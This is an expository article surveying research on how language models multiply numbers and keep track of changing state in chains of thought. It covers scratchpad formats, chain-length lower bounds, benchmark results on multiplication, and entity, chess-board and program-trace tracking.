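When two N-digit numbers are multiplied, the middle column adds up N single-digit products, and the carry into it depends on every column to its right. The first digit of the answer is often easier because it mostly depends on the answer's rough size.

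A model that writes the units first can recover carries from the digits it has written, as in addition, but with more work. Suppose it has written 9, 6 and 2 and needs the carry into the thousands. The hundreds products add up to 59 and the digit written there is 2, so the carry into the hundreds ended in 3. The tens products add up to only 36, so that carry was 3 and not 13. The hundreds column therefore came to 62, and 6 carries over. For numbers of up to nine digits, this method never needs more than three columns of products at once, though for nine-digit numbers those columns can contain 25 single-digit products. A model that writes the leading digit first can't use this method.

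### Six correct products and a wrong sum

A chain of thought can write out the digit products one by one, but it still has to add them up. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Kasliwal, 2026) trained six-layer transformers with about 10.6 million parameters, not counting the token tables, to do arithmetic with written steps. For 983 × 43, one model split the problem into (900 + 80 + 3) × (40 + 3) and got all six products right: 36000, 2700, 3200, 240, 120 and 9. It then added them in a single step and wrote 43992 instead of 42269.

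Kasliwal suggests adding one number at a time. If every digit and sign is one token, this takes:

| Running addition | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 36000 + 2700 = 38700 | 16 |
| 38700 + 3200 = 41900 | 16 |
| 41900 + 240 = 42140 | 15 |
| 42140 + 120 = 42260 | 15 |
| 42260 + 9 = 42269 | 13 |

The five additions take 75 tokens, compared with 31 for the single line. A chain that continues from each total ("36000 + 2700 = 38700 + 3200 = 41900" and so on) doesn't repeat the totals and takes 55 tokens.

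Kasliwal did not test this repair, and his results give a reason to doubt it would be enough. By the end of training, the models got 99% of additions with two- and three-digit numbers right but none of the 486 with four-digit numbers, which were longer than any in the addition training. The running additions for 983 × 43 all have five-digit totals, so the model would also have to learn longer additions.

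Kasliwal attributes the failure to depth, arguing that adding as many as nine numbers in one pass is too much for six layers. He bases this diagnosis on reading individual traces. But a network can add several numbers in parallel, so depth may not be the obstacle. Adding more numbers also makes the carries larger, so the one-column lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues described becomes less reliable. The best model got only 11.2% of 1,000 multiplications right, even though none was larger than three digits by two. Kasliwal had the models pick each token at random according to its probability, which causes some errors that always taking the most likely token would avoid.

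Larger models also have trouble with long sums of products. Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked seven models, from Llama 3 8B to Qwen3 235B, to add up single-digit products such as 6×7 + 5×3 + 8×4, working step by step. All seven were perfect with up to 12 products, but their accuracy collapsed somewhere between 20 and 30. The middle column of a 25-digit multiplication is a sum of this kind. Patil and colleagues attribute the failure to the architecture, because attention has no dedicated place to hold many values at once. But a chain that keeps a running total has to hold only one value, so the models may not have kept a running total. The scoring was also lenient, accepting answers within 0.5%, which is an error of about three for a sum of 25 products.

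The chain's length also depends on how it splits the work. Kasliwal's format uses N² products for two N-digit numbers. With a running total after each, two ten-digit numbers would need 99 totals of up to 20 digits, or almost 2,000 tokens for the totals alone. The school method multiplies the whole first number by one digit at a time, so 983 × 43 becomes 2949 + 39320, and ten-digit numbers need only nine running totals. But each partial product is a larger step, with its own carries. The last additions also involve numbers of about 20 digits, and most of the models that Bie and colleagues tested already made a noticeable share of errors when adding just two numbers of that length.

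Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, train Llama 3.2, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to multiply in much smaller steps. To compute 5847 × 2, the model names a digit of 5847, multiplies it by 2, adds the carry, compares the result with 10, takes its last digit, attaches that digit to the left of the answer so far, and records the new carry. They train the model on these operations separately before combining them. The model needs training even to name a digit, because Llama 3 models read up to three digits as one token. Each digit product takes on the order of a hundred tokens, so multiplying two ten-digit numbers would take around ten thousand tokens before the final additions.

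### Learning to multiply in one pass per digit

Bai and colleagues tested whether small transformers, trained from scratch, could learn to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out the steps. They wrote all numbers with the units digit first. When trained only on problems and answers, a two-layer model got about 81% of the digits right but less than 1% of the full products. A 12-layer model did no better. Both models learned the digits at the two ends of the answer but never the middle ones.

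When the team instead trained the same two-layer model with written steps and gradually removed them (a procedure described later in the report), the model got every test problem right without writing any intermediate steps. So two layers are enough to express the multiplication, but ordinary training doesn't find the right weights.

Bai and colleagues then examined how the successful model works. At each position after the start of the second number, a first-layer attention head attends to one digit from each number, so the position can store their product. The second layer collects the stored products it needs. To write the hundreds digit, for example, the model uses these:

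- At the units digit of the second number, it has stored that digit times the hundreds digit of the first number.
- At the hundreds digit of the second number, it has stored the other two products that belong to the hundreds column.
- At the first answer digit, it has stored the two products of the tens column, which it needs for the carry.

This pattern is called an attention tree. The pass that writes the hundreds digit doesn't have to compute everything itself, because earlier positions have already computed the products in parallel. Filler tokens probably help large models in a similar way.

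The researchers could also read the running sum of each column much more accurately from the internal vectors of the successful model than from those of the failed one. They therefore retrained the two-layer model with an extra training signal (an *auxiliary loss*) that rewarded two of its attention heads for predicting the running sum at every answer digit. The model reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps. For 983 × 43, the extra targets would be 9, 36, 62, 42 and 4. These targets carry more information than the answer digits, since an answer digit of 2 fits a running sum of 62 as well as one of 32. The method requires knowing which intermediate value the model needs, and this is unknown for many tasks.

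A change in the text format can have a similar effect. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer transformer with 4.8 million parameters on a million four-by-four-digit multiplications. The model wrote the leading digit first and had no chain of thought. With no spaces between digits, it got 1% of the products right in a single training run. With a space between digits, it got 89%, 80% and 78% right in three runs.

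A space before each answer digit gives the model an extra position. Without it, the vector at one digit has to represent that digit and also work out the next one. Satariyan and colleagues think that doing both is the problem, though they haven't ruled out that the spaces help by adding room for computation or by making columns easier to align. They found that the vectors at these spaces encode the carry. When they replaced one of these vectors with the vector from a problem with a different carry, the answer digit changed to match the new carry in up to 84% of cases.

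As in Bai's experiments, the model learned the outer digits first and the middle ones last, and its remaining errors were almost always off by one. The same kind of model with written steps reached 100% accuracy after 13,000 training steps, about an eighth as many as the version without written steps received.

Without reinforcement learning, written steps have to be common in the training data for models to learn multiplication from them. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes small models that learned multiplication quickly when every training example showed the working of the school method. When only 10% or 25% of the examples did, the models' most likely answers stayed almost always wrong until reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised accuracy to 100%.

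### How short the chain can be

The school method takes on the order of N² tokens. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that a certain kind of transformer needs on the order of N tokens just to get the middle digit of a product of two N-digit binary numbers. In this kind, each attention head attends to exactly one position, which is called *hard attention*. The proof runs roughly like this:

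1. Fix the values of a small share of the input digits, chosen so that every vector in the network depends on only a few of the remaining digits. This number of digits doesn't grow with N.
2. Each token of the chain then also depends on only a few of the free digits, so fixing those digits fixes the token.
3. If the chain is much shorter than N, this fixes every token of the chain and the answer, while most input digits are still free.
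4. But the free digits can still change the middle digit of the product. So the chain can't be that short.

They also constructed a chain of about N·log N tokens that gives the whole product, using the Fourier transform, a standard tool for fast multiplication. Between this and the school method lies Karatsuba's method from the 1960s, which replaces four half-length multiplications with three and takes about N^1.585 operations. For numbers with 1,000 binary digits, and ignoring constant factors, the lengths are:

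| Chain | Approximate growth | Tokens for N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound (middle digit only) | N | 1,000 |
| Fourier transform | N·log₂N | 10,000 |
| Karatsuba | N^1.585 | 57,000 |
| School method | N² | 1,000,000 |

The constant factors matter in practice, and a shorter chain may have harder steps. In a fast Fourier transform, each step multiplies and adds numbers several digits long, while the school method needs only the multiplication table and small additions. Amiri and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to multiply binary numbers of up to 16 digits. The models succeeded at every length with the Fourier chain, but without a chain they failed to generalize and did worst on the middle digits.

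The lower bound applies to the hardest inputs, not the average ones, and to models whose numbers of layers and heads stay fixed as the inputs grow. Its most restrictive assumption is hard attention. Real attention heads can average over many positions, and multiplication is in TC0, so a transformer with enough numerical precision could in principle multiply without any chain. It is an open question whether some other kind of transformer can learn much shorter chains. The bound describes how chain length grows with input length, so it doesn't conflict with Bai's two-layer model, which needed no chain to multiply four-digit numbers.

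At the other extreme, *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) makes every step as local as possible. It arranges all the digit products of two binary numbers in a grid. At each step, every product moves diagonally toward its column and carries move one cell, so each cell depends only on its immediate neighbors. A network with 321 parameters, trained on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits, learned this rule and, in tests, multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 digits without error.

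Wei concludes that the long-range dependencies in multiplication come from writing the numbers in a line. But his network updates the whole grid at once, while a chain of thought would have to write it out token by token. Multiplying two 64-digit binary numbers takes 67 steps on a grid of 8,192 cells, so writing out the grid after each step would take about 550,000 tokens. Small transformers trained on the same grid also learned the single step perfectly, but failed on larger grids when they had to repeat it. Wei attributes this to attention weights that depend on the size of the grid. The problem resembles the failure to copy strings longer than those in training.

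### How many digits current models can multiply

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, tested models on 10,000 multiplications, presented as text, images and, where possible, speech. They measure difficulty by *arithmetic load*, the total number of digits in the two numbers times the number of nonzero digits. Two four-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 8 × 8 = 64. For each model they fitted an S-shaped curve of accuracy against load. For numbers typed as digits, with no zeros among them, the curves give:

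| Model | 3×3 digits | 4×4 digits | 5×5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 21% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97% | 72% | 8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 68% | 0.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors up to a load of 100, which corresponds to multiplying two five-digit numbers. In an extended test, its accuracy began to fall at a load of about 360, with pairs of ten-digit numbers. It also wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took more than an hour, while they took minutes. Much of its advantage therefore probably comes from splitting the work into more steps.

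Accuracy drops too steeply between three and five digits to be explained by a constant error rate per digit product. If GPT-5.4 gets 68% of four-by-four problems right and each of the 16 digit products is equally likely to cause an error, the rate is 2.4% per product. At that rate, it would get 80% of three-digit problems and 55% of five-digit ones right, far from the fitted 99% and 0.6%. The pattern looks more like a limit on how much the model can do in the steps it writes.

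In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right and 4% of four-digit ones. Papers still cite these figures, but given the results above, they no longer describe what language models can do. Accuracy still drops steeply, though now at longer numbers.

An informal test suggests that newer models do better still. *LLM Mental Math*, by the GitHub user sanand0, asks models to multiply seven pairs of numbers, up to nine digits by nine, five times each. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. But the test has only one problem per length, and the longest, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, is an obvious choice that could easily be in the training data. The page also reports that no model solved this problem in May 2025, but the test's expected answer was wrong then because the software had rounded it, so a correct answer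 might not have counted.

A model may also multiply less accurately when it has to use a particular method. Balter and colleagues trained small add-ons for two Qwen models to use column multiplication, splitting into parts, or rounding and correcting. In 432 comparisons per model, the add-ons made 113 right answers wrong and one wrong answer right for one model, and 117 wrong and four right for the other. An add-on that taught only a general format for written steps also did mostly harm, so the cause may be the unfamiliar format more than the methods. A recurring error was a missing partial product, which can make a chain fail even if every step it contains is right.

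### What the errors look like

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) examined the wrong answers of five small open models on 16,991 multiplications of up to three digits by four. The models had to answer directly, in at most ten tokens, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models that reason first. Qwen3.5-2B, the model they studied most closely, got 56% of the problems right. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so checking their rough size would rarely catch them.

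The errors follow different patterns in different columns. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one in 92.7% of 3,542 cases, compared with about 44% expected by chance. In the two highest columns, 64% and 85% of the errors were off by one, as expected from a slightly wrong carry. These off-by-one errors cluster where a column only just carries or only just fails to. Bolton and colleagues looked for this pattern in two-digit multiplications and did not find it.

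The model seems to represent a digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) more robustly than the digit itself. That would fit what Bai and colleagues found in their much smaller model, where the digits' internal vectors differed mainly by parity. But the pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 68% and 70%, and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B, which also got far fewer problems right.

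An old arithmetic check would catch most errors of both kinds with a few dozen extra tokens. It replaces each number with its remainder after division by nine, found by adding the digits until one is left. For 983, the digits add up to 20 and then to 2, and for 43 they add up to 7. The product 2 × 7 = 14 reduces to 5, and so does 42269. The wrong answer from Kasliwal's model, 43992, reduces to 9, so it can't be right. The check catches any single wrong digit except a 0 in place of a 9 or the reverse, but it misses a partial product with the wrong number of zeros, because multiplying by ten doesn't change the remainder.

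## Keeping track of values that change

A procedure's *state* is everything that must be kept from one step to the next. In a running addition, such as the one for 983 × 43, the state is only the latest total. It is much larger in a program with many variables, a chess game with pieces on a 64-square board, or a story in which objects move from room to room. Each operation changes a small part of the state, and the chain of thought has to keep the rest available to later steps.

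A model can write the whole state out after every step (*full restatement*) or write only what changed (a *change log*). It can also mix the two. Take a procedure with 50 memory cells and 200 steps, each of which changes one cell:

| Format | Entries written | Where the current value of a cell stands |
|---|---|---|
| Full restatement after every step | 10,000 | In the previous row |
| Change log, with a restatement every ten steps | 1,200 | In the latest of up to ten log entries, or in the last restatement |
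| Change log only | 200 | In the latest of up to 200 log entries, or in the starting values |

Full restatement makes reading easy, because a cell's value is always the same distance back, one row up. The drawback is the amount of writing, nearly all of which is copying. If the model miscopies one entry in 10,000, only 37% of such chains are free of errors. An error also carries into later rows, since the model copies each row from the one before. At the same error rate, 98% of the 200-entry logs are free of errors. But to read a cell from the log, the model must find the latest of several entries for that cell in a single forward pass.

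### Finding the latest entry

*Last-occurrence retrieval* is hard for attention because every entry for a cell matches the cell's name equally well. A head could favor recent entries by lowering each score in proportion to distance, as the ALiBi encoding does. For the later of two entries for the same cell, ten tokens apart, to get 20 times the weight, their scores must differ by 3, so the penalty must be 0.3 points per token. If a matching name adds 30 points, the penalty cancels that at a distance of 100 tokens, and nearby entries for other cells then score higher than the right one. A smaller penalty works over longer distances but blends old and new values.

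Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this by giving models a randomly ordered list of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock", and asking for the last value of each category. Each category received between 3 and 400 updates. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. With 400 updates, all but one of the medium-sized models scored zero, while the largest models still did fairly well. Accuracy held up better in bigger models, but a longer context window made no difference.

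When there were few updates, a wrong answer was usually a value from just before the last one. As the number of updates grew, the models returned much older values, and eventually they often gave one of the first few or a word that was not in the list. Telling the models to ignore earlier entries barely helped.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports that old values disrupted the recall of new ones more than the reverse in all 39 models it covers. More than 97% of the wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty, so a model that misreads its own log would probably keep working with the wrong value.

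### Signposts and counted changes

Kraus and colleagues designed a log that a model can read without finding the latest entry. It gets around the TC0 limit on chains that have a fixed vocabulary and must work at ever greater lengths. The proof of that limit uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs can test tokens, count the earlier tokens that meet a condition, and compare such counts. Under an idealized account of training, a transformer learns to continue a chain to greater lengths if a C-RASP program can produce that chain. The proof then runs as follows:

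1. The program draws on the input only through a fixed number of counts, say c of them.
2. For an input of N tokens, each count lies between 0 and N, so there are at most (N + 1)^c combinations.
3. Everything the program writes afterwards follows from these counts and from its own earlier output. The final answer therefore depends only on the combination, however long the chain is.
4. A threshold circuit of fixed depth can compute the counts and look up the answer in a table with one entry per combination, which keeps its size polynomial.

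The theorem applies to a model that has to use the same method on ever longer problems. It doesn't rule out chains that work at the lengths a model has trained on.

A chain can go beyond the limit only if it avoids both copying arbitrary strings and last-occurrence retrieval. To handle the copying, Kraus and colleagues use the signpost tokens described earlier, one for each memory cell. Their proof needs an unlimited number of these tokens, but a large finite set is enough in practice because every real model has a maximum text length.

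For last-occurrence retrieval, each log entry records the old value as well as the new one, and the model makes an entry only when the value changes. The current value then follows from counting. Take a cell that starts at 0 and has the log entries 0 → 1, 1 → 0 and 0 → 1:

| Value | Starting value? | Changes into it | Changes out of it | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

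The cell holds the value with a balance of 1. The order of the entries doesn't matter, so the model doesn't have to work out which came last. Counting would fail if the entries left out the old values. For example, "set to 1, set to 0, set to 1" and "set to 1, set to 1, set to 0" contain the same entries, but the first leaves the cell at 1 and the second at 0.

Kraus and colleagues proved that a chain in this format can reproduce any computer program and still, under the same idealized training, extend to greater lengths. It needs four tokens per elementary operation: the state of the program, the label of the cell, a separator, and the change. The construction by Schnabel and colleagues described earlier instead rewrites the entire memory each time.

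The counting format has its own weaknesses. Suppose the model fails to log the change 1 → 0 in the example. The entries 0 → 1 and 0 → 1 remain, and the balances are −1 and 2. If the cell then changes to 0 and the model logs 1 → 0, the count gives 1, which is wrong. A model that could find the latest entry would get this right, because each new entry replaces the old ones. Counting also gets harder as the log grows. After a thousand changes, the two totals are about 500 each and differ by one, and such a small difference is easy to lose in an average.

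### Tests on parity, formulas and swaps

Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with about 25 million parameters on problems of up to 30 elements and tested them on up to 60. They compared chains with and without the new formats on three tasks:

- *Parity.* The chain that writes the running result after every bit failed on longer strings, while the alternating chain described earlier worked up to twice the training length.
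- *Boolean formulas.* In the plain format, the model writes the truth value of each part of a nested formula in order. With signposts, each part has a number, and each operation names the numbers of the parts it needs. This clearly improved results on longer formulas.
- *Swaps.* Five objects sit in five places, and each step swaps two of them. The plain chain is a full restatement, with all five places written out after every swap. With signposts added, it worked up to about 1.7 times the training length. Replacing the restatement with a log of old and new objects improved it further.

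In a variant of the swap task with only two kinds of object, the team looked at the first error in each chain. Signposts greatly reduced the number of wrong copies. On longer problems, most of the remaining errors were wrong state updates, which stayed rare only with the change log.

The results show what the formats can do in favorable conditions. For each format, the team trained 21 models and reported the best three, chosen partly by their accuracy on longer problems. When trained on problems with up to 50 swaps, most models failed to generalize even with the new formats, and the team suspects they needed more training.

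The formats also helped pretrained models. The team tested Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B with five worked examples in the prompt, using ordinary numbers as signposts. On formulas and swaps of length 10 to 30, signposts generally raised accuracy, especially at the longer lengths. In another test, the models read a list of assignments such as "node_b = 0" and had to give final values without reasoning. All three did much better when comments gave the old and new value of each changed variable.

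This is weaker evidence for counting than it looks. In the paper's printed example, no variable changes more than once, so the comment itself marks the latest value. Writing the comments also requires knowing the old values.

### More values to track

Models become less accurate when they have to track more values, even when the text stays the same length. In a second experiment, Wang and Sun kept all 46 categories in the list and varied how many the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick got almost every value right when it tracked two categories and less than 5% right when it tracked all 46. They scored each value separately, so the drop isn't just due to requiring more answers to be right at once. They compare the drop to the limits of human working memory, but this doesn't explain it, since the model writes each value in its own forward passes and could do each lookup independently.

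In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) had models count how often each of several words occurs in a passage, which requires one running count per word. The table shows pass@5 scores on passages of 150 to 400 words. Each model got five tries at each of 20 problems, and pass@5 usually counts a problem as solved if at least one try is correct.

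| Model | 1 word | 3 words | 6 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 50% | 30% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65% | 15% | 5% |

Part of the decline is unavoidable, because all the counts have to be right. If DeepSeek R1 counted six words one at a time, with five tries for each, its 90% accuracy per word would give it a 53% chance of getting all six right. It reached 35% when counting them together, but with only 20 problems per setting, the difference could be chance. OpenAI's o1, the best of these models, also fell below 40% when it had to count at least three words in passages of 2,000 words or more.

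*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reduces the state to a single number and varies how much work the model does before writing it down. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives K words, looks up their values, adds them to the running total and writes the new total.

With K = 1 and no reasoning, the models' accuracy on single turns fell as the conversation went on. All but the smallest models got the first turn right every time, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be at least about 4.5% per turn to produce this, which doesn't fit a perfect first turn.

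The team then replaced the model's earlier answers with answers it chose. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, although models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. The more errors the team put into the history, the more errors the models made, and larger models were no less susceptible. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. A wrong total therefore makes later totals wrong and also makes new mistakes more likely. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect. Deleting the earlier turns reduced it, which is possible here because each new total depends only on the last one.

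Raising K makes each turn a bigger step. The team looked for the largest K at which a model got at least 80% of totals right in a single turn. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 failed at K = 2. With reasoning, DeepSeek R1 reached a K of about 200, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached more than 1,000. If GPT-5's error rate were constant, it would be at most about 0.02% per step.

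Newer models are no longer limited to one step without reasoning, as the one-pass results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra showed. But those tests don't measure how long a model can track a state accurately while also updating it.

### Objects moved between boxes

In *entity tracking*, a text describes where things are, moves some of them, and then asks about one place. The simplest case has no moves. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how Llama 3 70B and two other models answer questions about short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. They found a mechanism that they call a *lookback*:

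1. The model gives each character, container and drink an internal label for its order of appearance, such as "first character".
2. At the word for the drink, it stores the labels of the matching character and container. These serve as an *address*. Next to them it stores the drink's own label, the *payload*.
3. When the question names a character and a container, the model builds a copy of their labels at the end of the text. This copy is the *pointer*.
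4. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings back the payload. A second lookback uses the drink's label to fetch the word itself.

To test the last stage, the team moved internal vectors from one story into another. In layers 34 to 52, the vector at the final position carried the pointer. Transplanting it made the model name the drink in the place the pointer referred to, which was the right answer to neither story. From layer 56 on, the transplanted vector carried the word itself.

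A lookback has one address for each fact. If the text later changes the contents of a container, two places in the text have the same address, and the model again has to pick the later one.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined this case with a benchmark by Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster. Seven boxes hold objects, the text puts in, removes or moves some of them, and the model completes a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". The team trained simple classifiers on CodeLlama 13B's internal vectors at the last word before the answer. The classifiers detected whether an object was in the queried box with almost 90% accuracy, but they located objects across all the boxes with less than 30% accuracy, so that vector did not represent the contents of every box. The team also found no sign that the model worked through the changes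 one by one in successive layers. Instead, it collected all the relevant operations at once when it reached the question.

This method has no natural way to handle order or undo an operation. For removals, the model attaches a tag to the object that makes it less likely to name that object later. The tag applies to the object in every box, not only the one it was removed from. Since each object occurs only once in the original benchmark, this never causes an error there. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three new kinds of problem in which it should, and measured how often the models wrongly left out the object:

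| Problem | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes the hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag in a single layer restored the missing object in 66% and 73% of CodeLlama's failures on the first two kinds of problem, but only 24% on the third. To reintroduce an object, the model has to put two operations in order, and erasing the tag doesn't supply that order. The larger model almost always got this right.

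The models also represent which box an object was removed from, but this signal weakens steadily as operations accumulate. Tang and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought helps because it splits the text into shorter stretches over which the signal has to last.

Mozer and colleagues describe a similar failure in a newer model. They asked Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". In fast mode, the model answered "lower" to 60 and 41, and then "higher" to 70. With reasoning on, it chose 42 in its written reasoning, yet answered "lower" when the user guessed 42.

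### Combining changes before applying them

Models can also track state by merging the changes themselves, which is called an *associative scan*. Two successive rearrangements of some objects amount to a single one that applies to any starting order, such as "whatever was in place 1 is now in place 3". A model can therefore merge neighboring stretches of changes. Each layer doubles the number of changes a stretch covers, as in the lookups that Tian and colleagues analyzed, so 64 changes take six layers.

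In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers, some from scratch and some already pretrained, to track the order of objects as they are rearranged. Every model learned one of two methods, and none stepped through the changes in order. Some models used a plain associative scan. Others first worked out whether the number of two-object swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used a scan to choose among the rest. That second scan was hard to learn robustly, and the choice of method sometimes made a large difference on long sequences. The method a model learned varied between training runs, but training on a suitable intermediate task first could steer it.

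The model can merge changes only if it can combine them without knowing the state they act on, as it can with swaps. The effect of an instruction such as "if Box 2 holds the key, empty Box 5" depends on the state, so the merged rule must cover every possible case and may become too large to store in a vector. If it does, the model has to apply the changes in order, with each result in a higher layer than the one before, so the number of layers limits how many changes it can apply. Mozer and colleagues point out that looping the layers delays this limit but doesn't remove it. Program traces, covered in the next section, contain many conditional changes.

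### Board positions from a list of moves

Standard chess notation records each move but usually omits the square the piece left. For example, "Nf3" means that a knight moved to f3. To decide whether that knight is still there, a model can't just look for the latest mention of f3, because a later "Nd4" may refer to this knight or the other one. Some chess programs write both squares, as in "g1f3", but leave out the piece. In that notation, the model must identify the piece on a square by following it back through its earlier moves, one lookup after another. In Othello, a single move can turn over several rows of pieces, and the list of moves doesn't include which ones.

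Models trained on the moves of such games can still learn to track the board. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues showed that simple classifiers can recover the board position from the internal vectors of a transformer trained on Othello games. This result differs from the box experiments, probably because the legal moves in Othello depend on the whole board at every turn, while the box problems require the contents of only one box, and only at the end.

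*Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of ten million games, tests whether models can give the exact position after a sequence of moves. The table below shows the share of positions that small models trained for this task got entirely right. For the last column, a model also had to give whose turn it is, the special rules still in force and two move counters.

| Model | All 64 squares | Complete state |
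|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 81.3% | 72.9% |
| SLiCE | 85.0% | 73.5% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 87.4% | 61.2% |
| Mamba-3 | 92.1% | 81.1% |

If errors on different squares were independent, the transformer's score would correspond to about one wrong square in 300. The three recurrent models, which update a memory of fixed size as they read, all did better on the board. A chess position is small and each move overwrites part of it, so it suits a fixed-size memory, even one too small for copying a long random text. Gated DeltaNet scored low on the complete state mainly because of the counters.

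General-purpose models do far worse at this, even when they can reason at length. In the blindfold games of *ChessArena* (2025), where the models had no board to look at, DeepSeek R1 reconstructed 5% of positions correctly and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking 1%. Restating the whole board after every move would take 64 entries each time, or more than 5,000 for a game of 40 moves by each side. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o's reconstructed boards became less accurate as the list of moves grew. The model still almost always proposed a legal next move, so legal play is weak evidence that a model has tracked the position correctly.

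The newest evidence is an engineering decision in *Zugwise* (2026), a program that reads handwritten records of chess games. It leaves the board to an ordinary chess program, which applies each move exactly. Its developers wrote in November 2026 that current language models still do not reliably maintain an exact board over a whole game, but they did not measure this.

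## Tracing the execution of a program

A language model can predict what a program prints by going through it line by line in its chain of thought. At each step, the model has to pick the line that runs next (the *command*) and work out the resulting state, here the values of the variables. The tracking tasks in the previous section listed every change in order, but a program with loops and branches does not, because a line can run many times or never, depending on the state.

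### A short loop and its trace

This Python function sorts a list, then adds each item to a total if the item is larger than the total so far:

```
def f(a):
    a = sorted(a)
    t = 0
    for x in a:
        if x > t:
            t = t + x
    return t
```

For the list [4, 1, 3], the full trace is:

| Command | Change in the state | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| a = sorted(a) | a = [1, 3, 4] | The order of the whole list |
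| t = 0 | t = 0 | Nothing |
| for x in a | x = 1 | The first item |
| if x > t | none | Whether 1 > 0 |
| t = t + x | t = 1 | 0 + 1 |
| for x in a | x = 3 | The item after 1 |
| if x > t | none | Whether 3 > 1 |
| t = t + x | t = 4 | 1 + 3 |
| for x in a | x = 4 | The item after 3 |
| if x > t | none | Whether 4 > 4 |
| for x in a | none | Whether the list has ended |
| return t | returns 4 | The latest value of t |

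Most rows take one or two lookups and a small calculation. The comparisons are easy to overlook because the trace doesn't record their results. The model has to evaluate 4 > 4 internally, and only the next command shows the result.

The call to sorted is a much larger step. To write the first item of the result, the model has to find the smallest item in the whole list, which may have a thousand entries. A line that replaces letters throughout a long string also hides a loop. MD5, a function that turns a text into a short code, is an extreme case because it runs 64 operations in a row on each block of the text. A model can also create large steps itself, for instance by writing "after the loop, t = 4". Tracing line by line therefore doesn't guarantee small steps, since one line can require any amount of computation.

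### Wrong commands and wrong states

Models that train on such traces are called *code world models*. *CWM* (2025), from Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, describes one with 32 billion parameters. The team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the variables after each line, writing two dots in place of any value that stayed the same. CruxEval tests whether models can predict the output of 800 short Python functions. In a test with smaller models, adding traces to the training data raised CruxEval accuracy from 44.6% to 73.9%, but made no difference to how often the models fixed bugs in real software.

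*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) tested how long this model can keep a state correct. Each program sets five variables and then reorders them 8 to 128 times, with lines such as "a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d". The model writes the values after every line, so each new state depends only on the previous one and the current line.

Accuracy fell as the programs grew and collapsed beyond 64 lines, usually because the model miscopied the next command, which made every later state wrong too. When Rahmani inserted the correct command at each step and left only the state to the model, it got 90% of the 128-line programs right. If the error rate were constant, it would be about 0.08% per step, and the model would have an even chance of getting through about 840 steps without an error. Rahmani writes that the state stays right for hundreds of steps, but the longest test had 128 steps.

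GPT-5's accuracy also fell with length, but the comparison is uneven because GPT-5 had to give the final values without an explanation, and Rahmani doesn't report how much it could reason beforehand.

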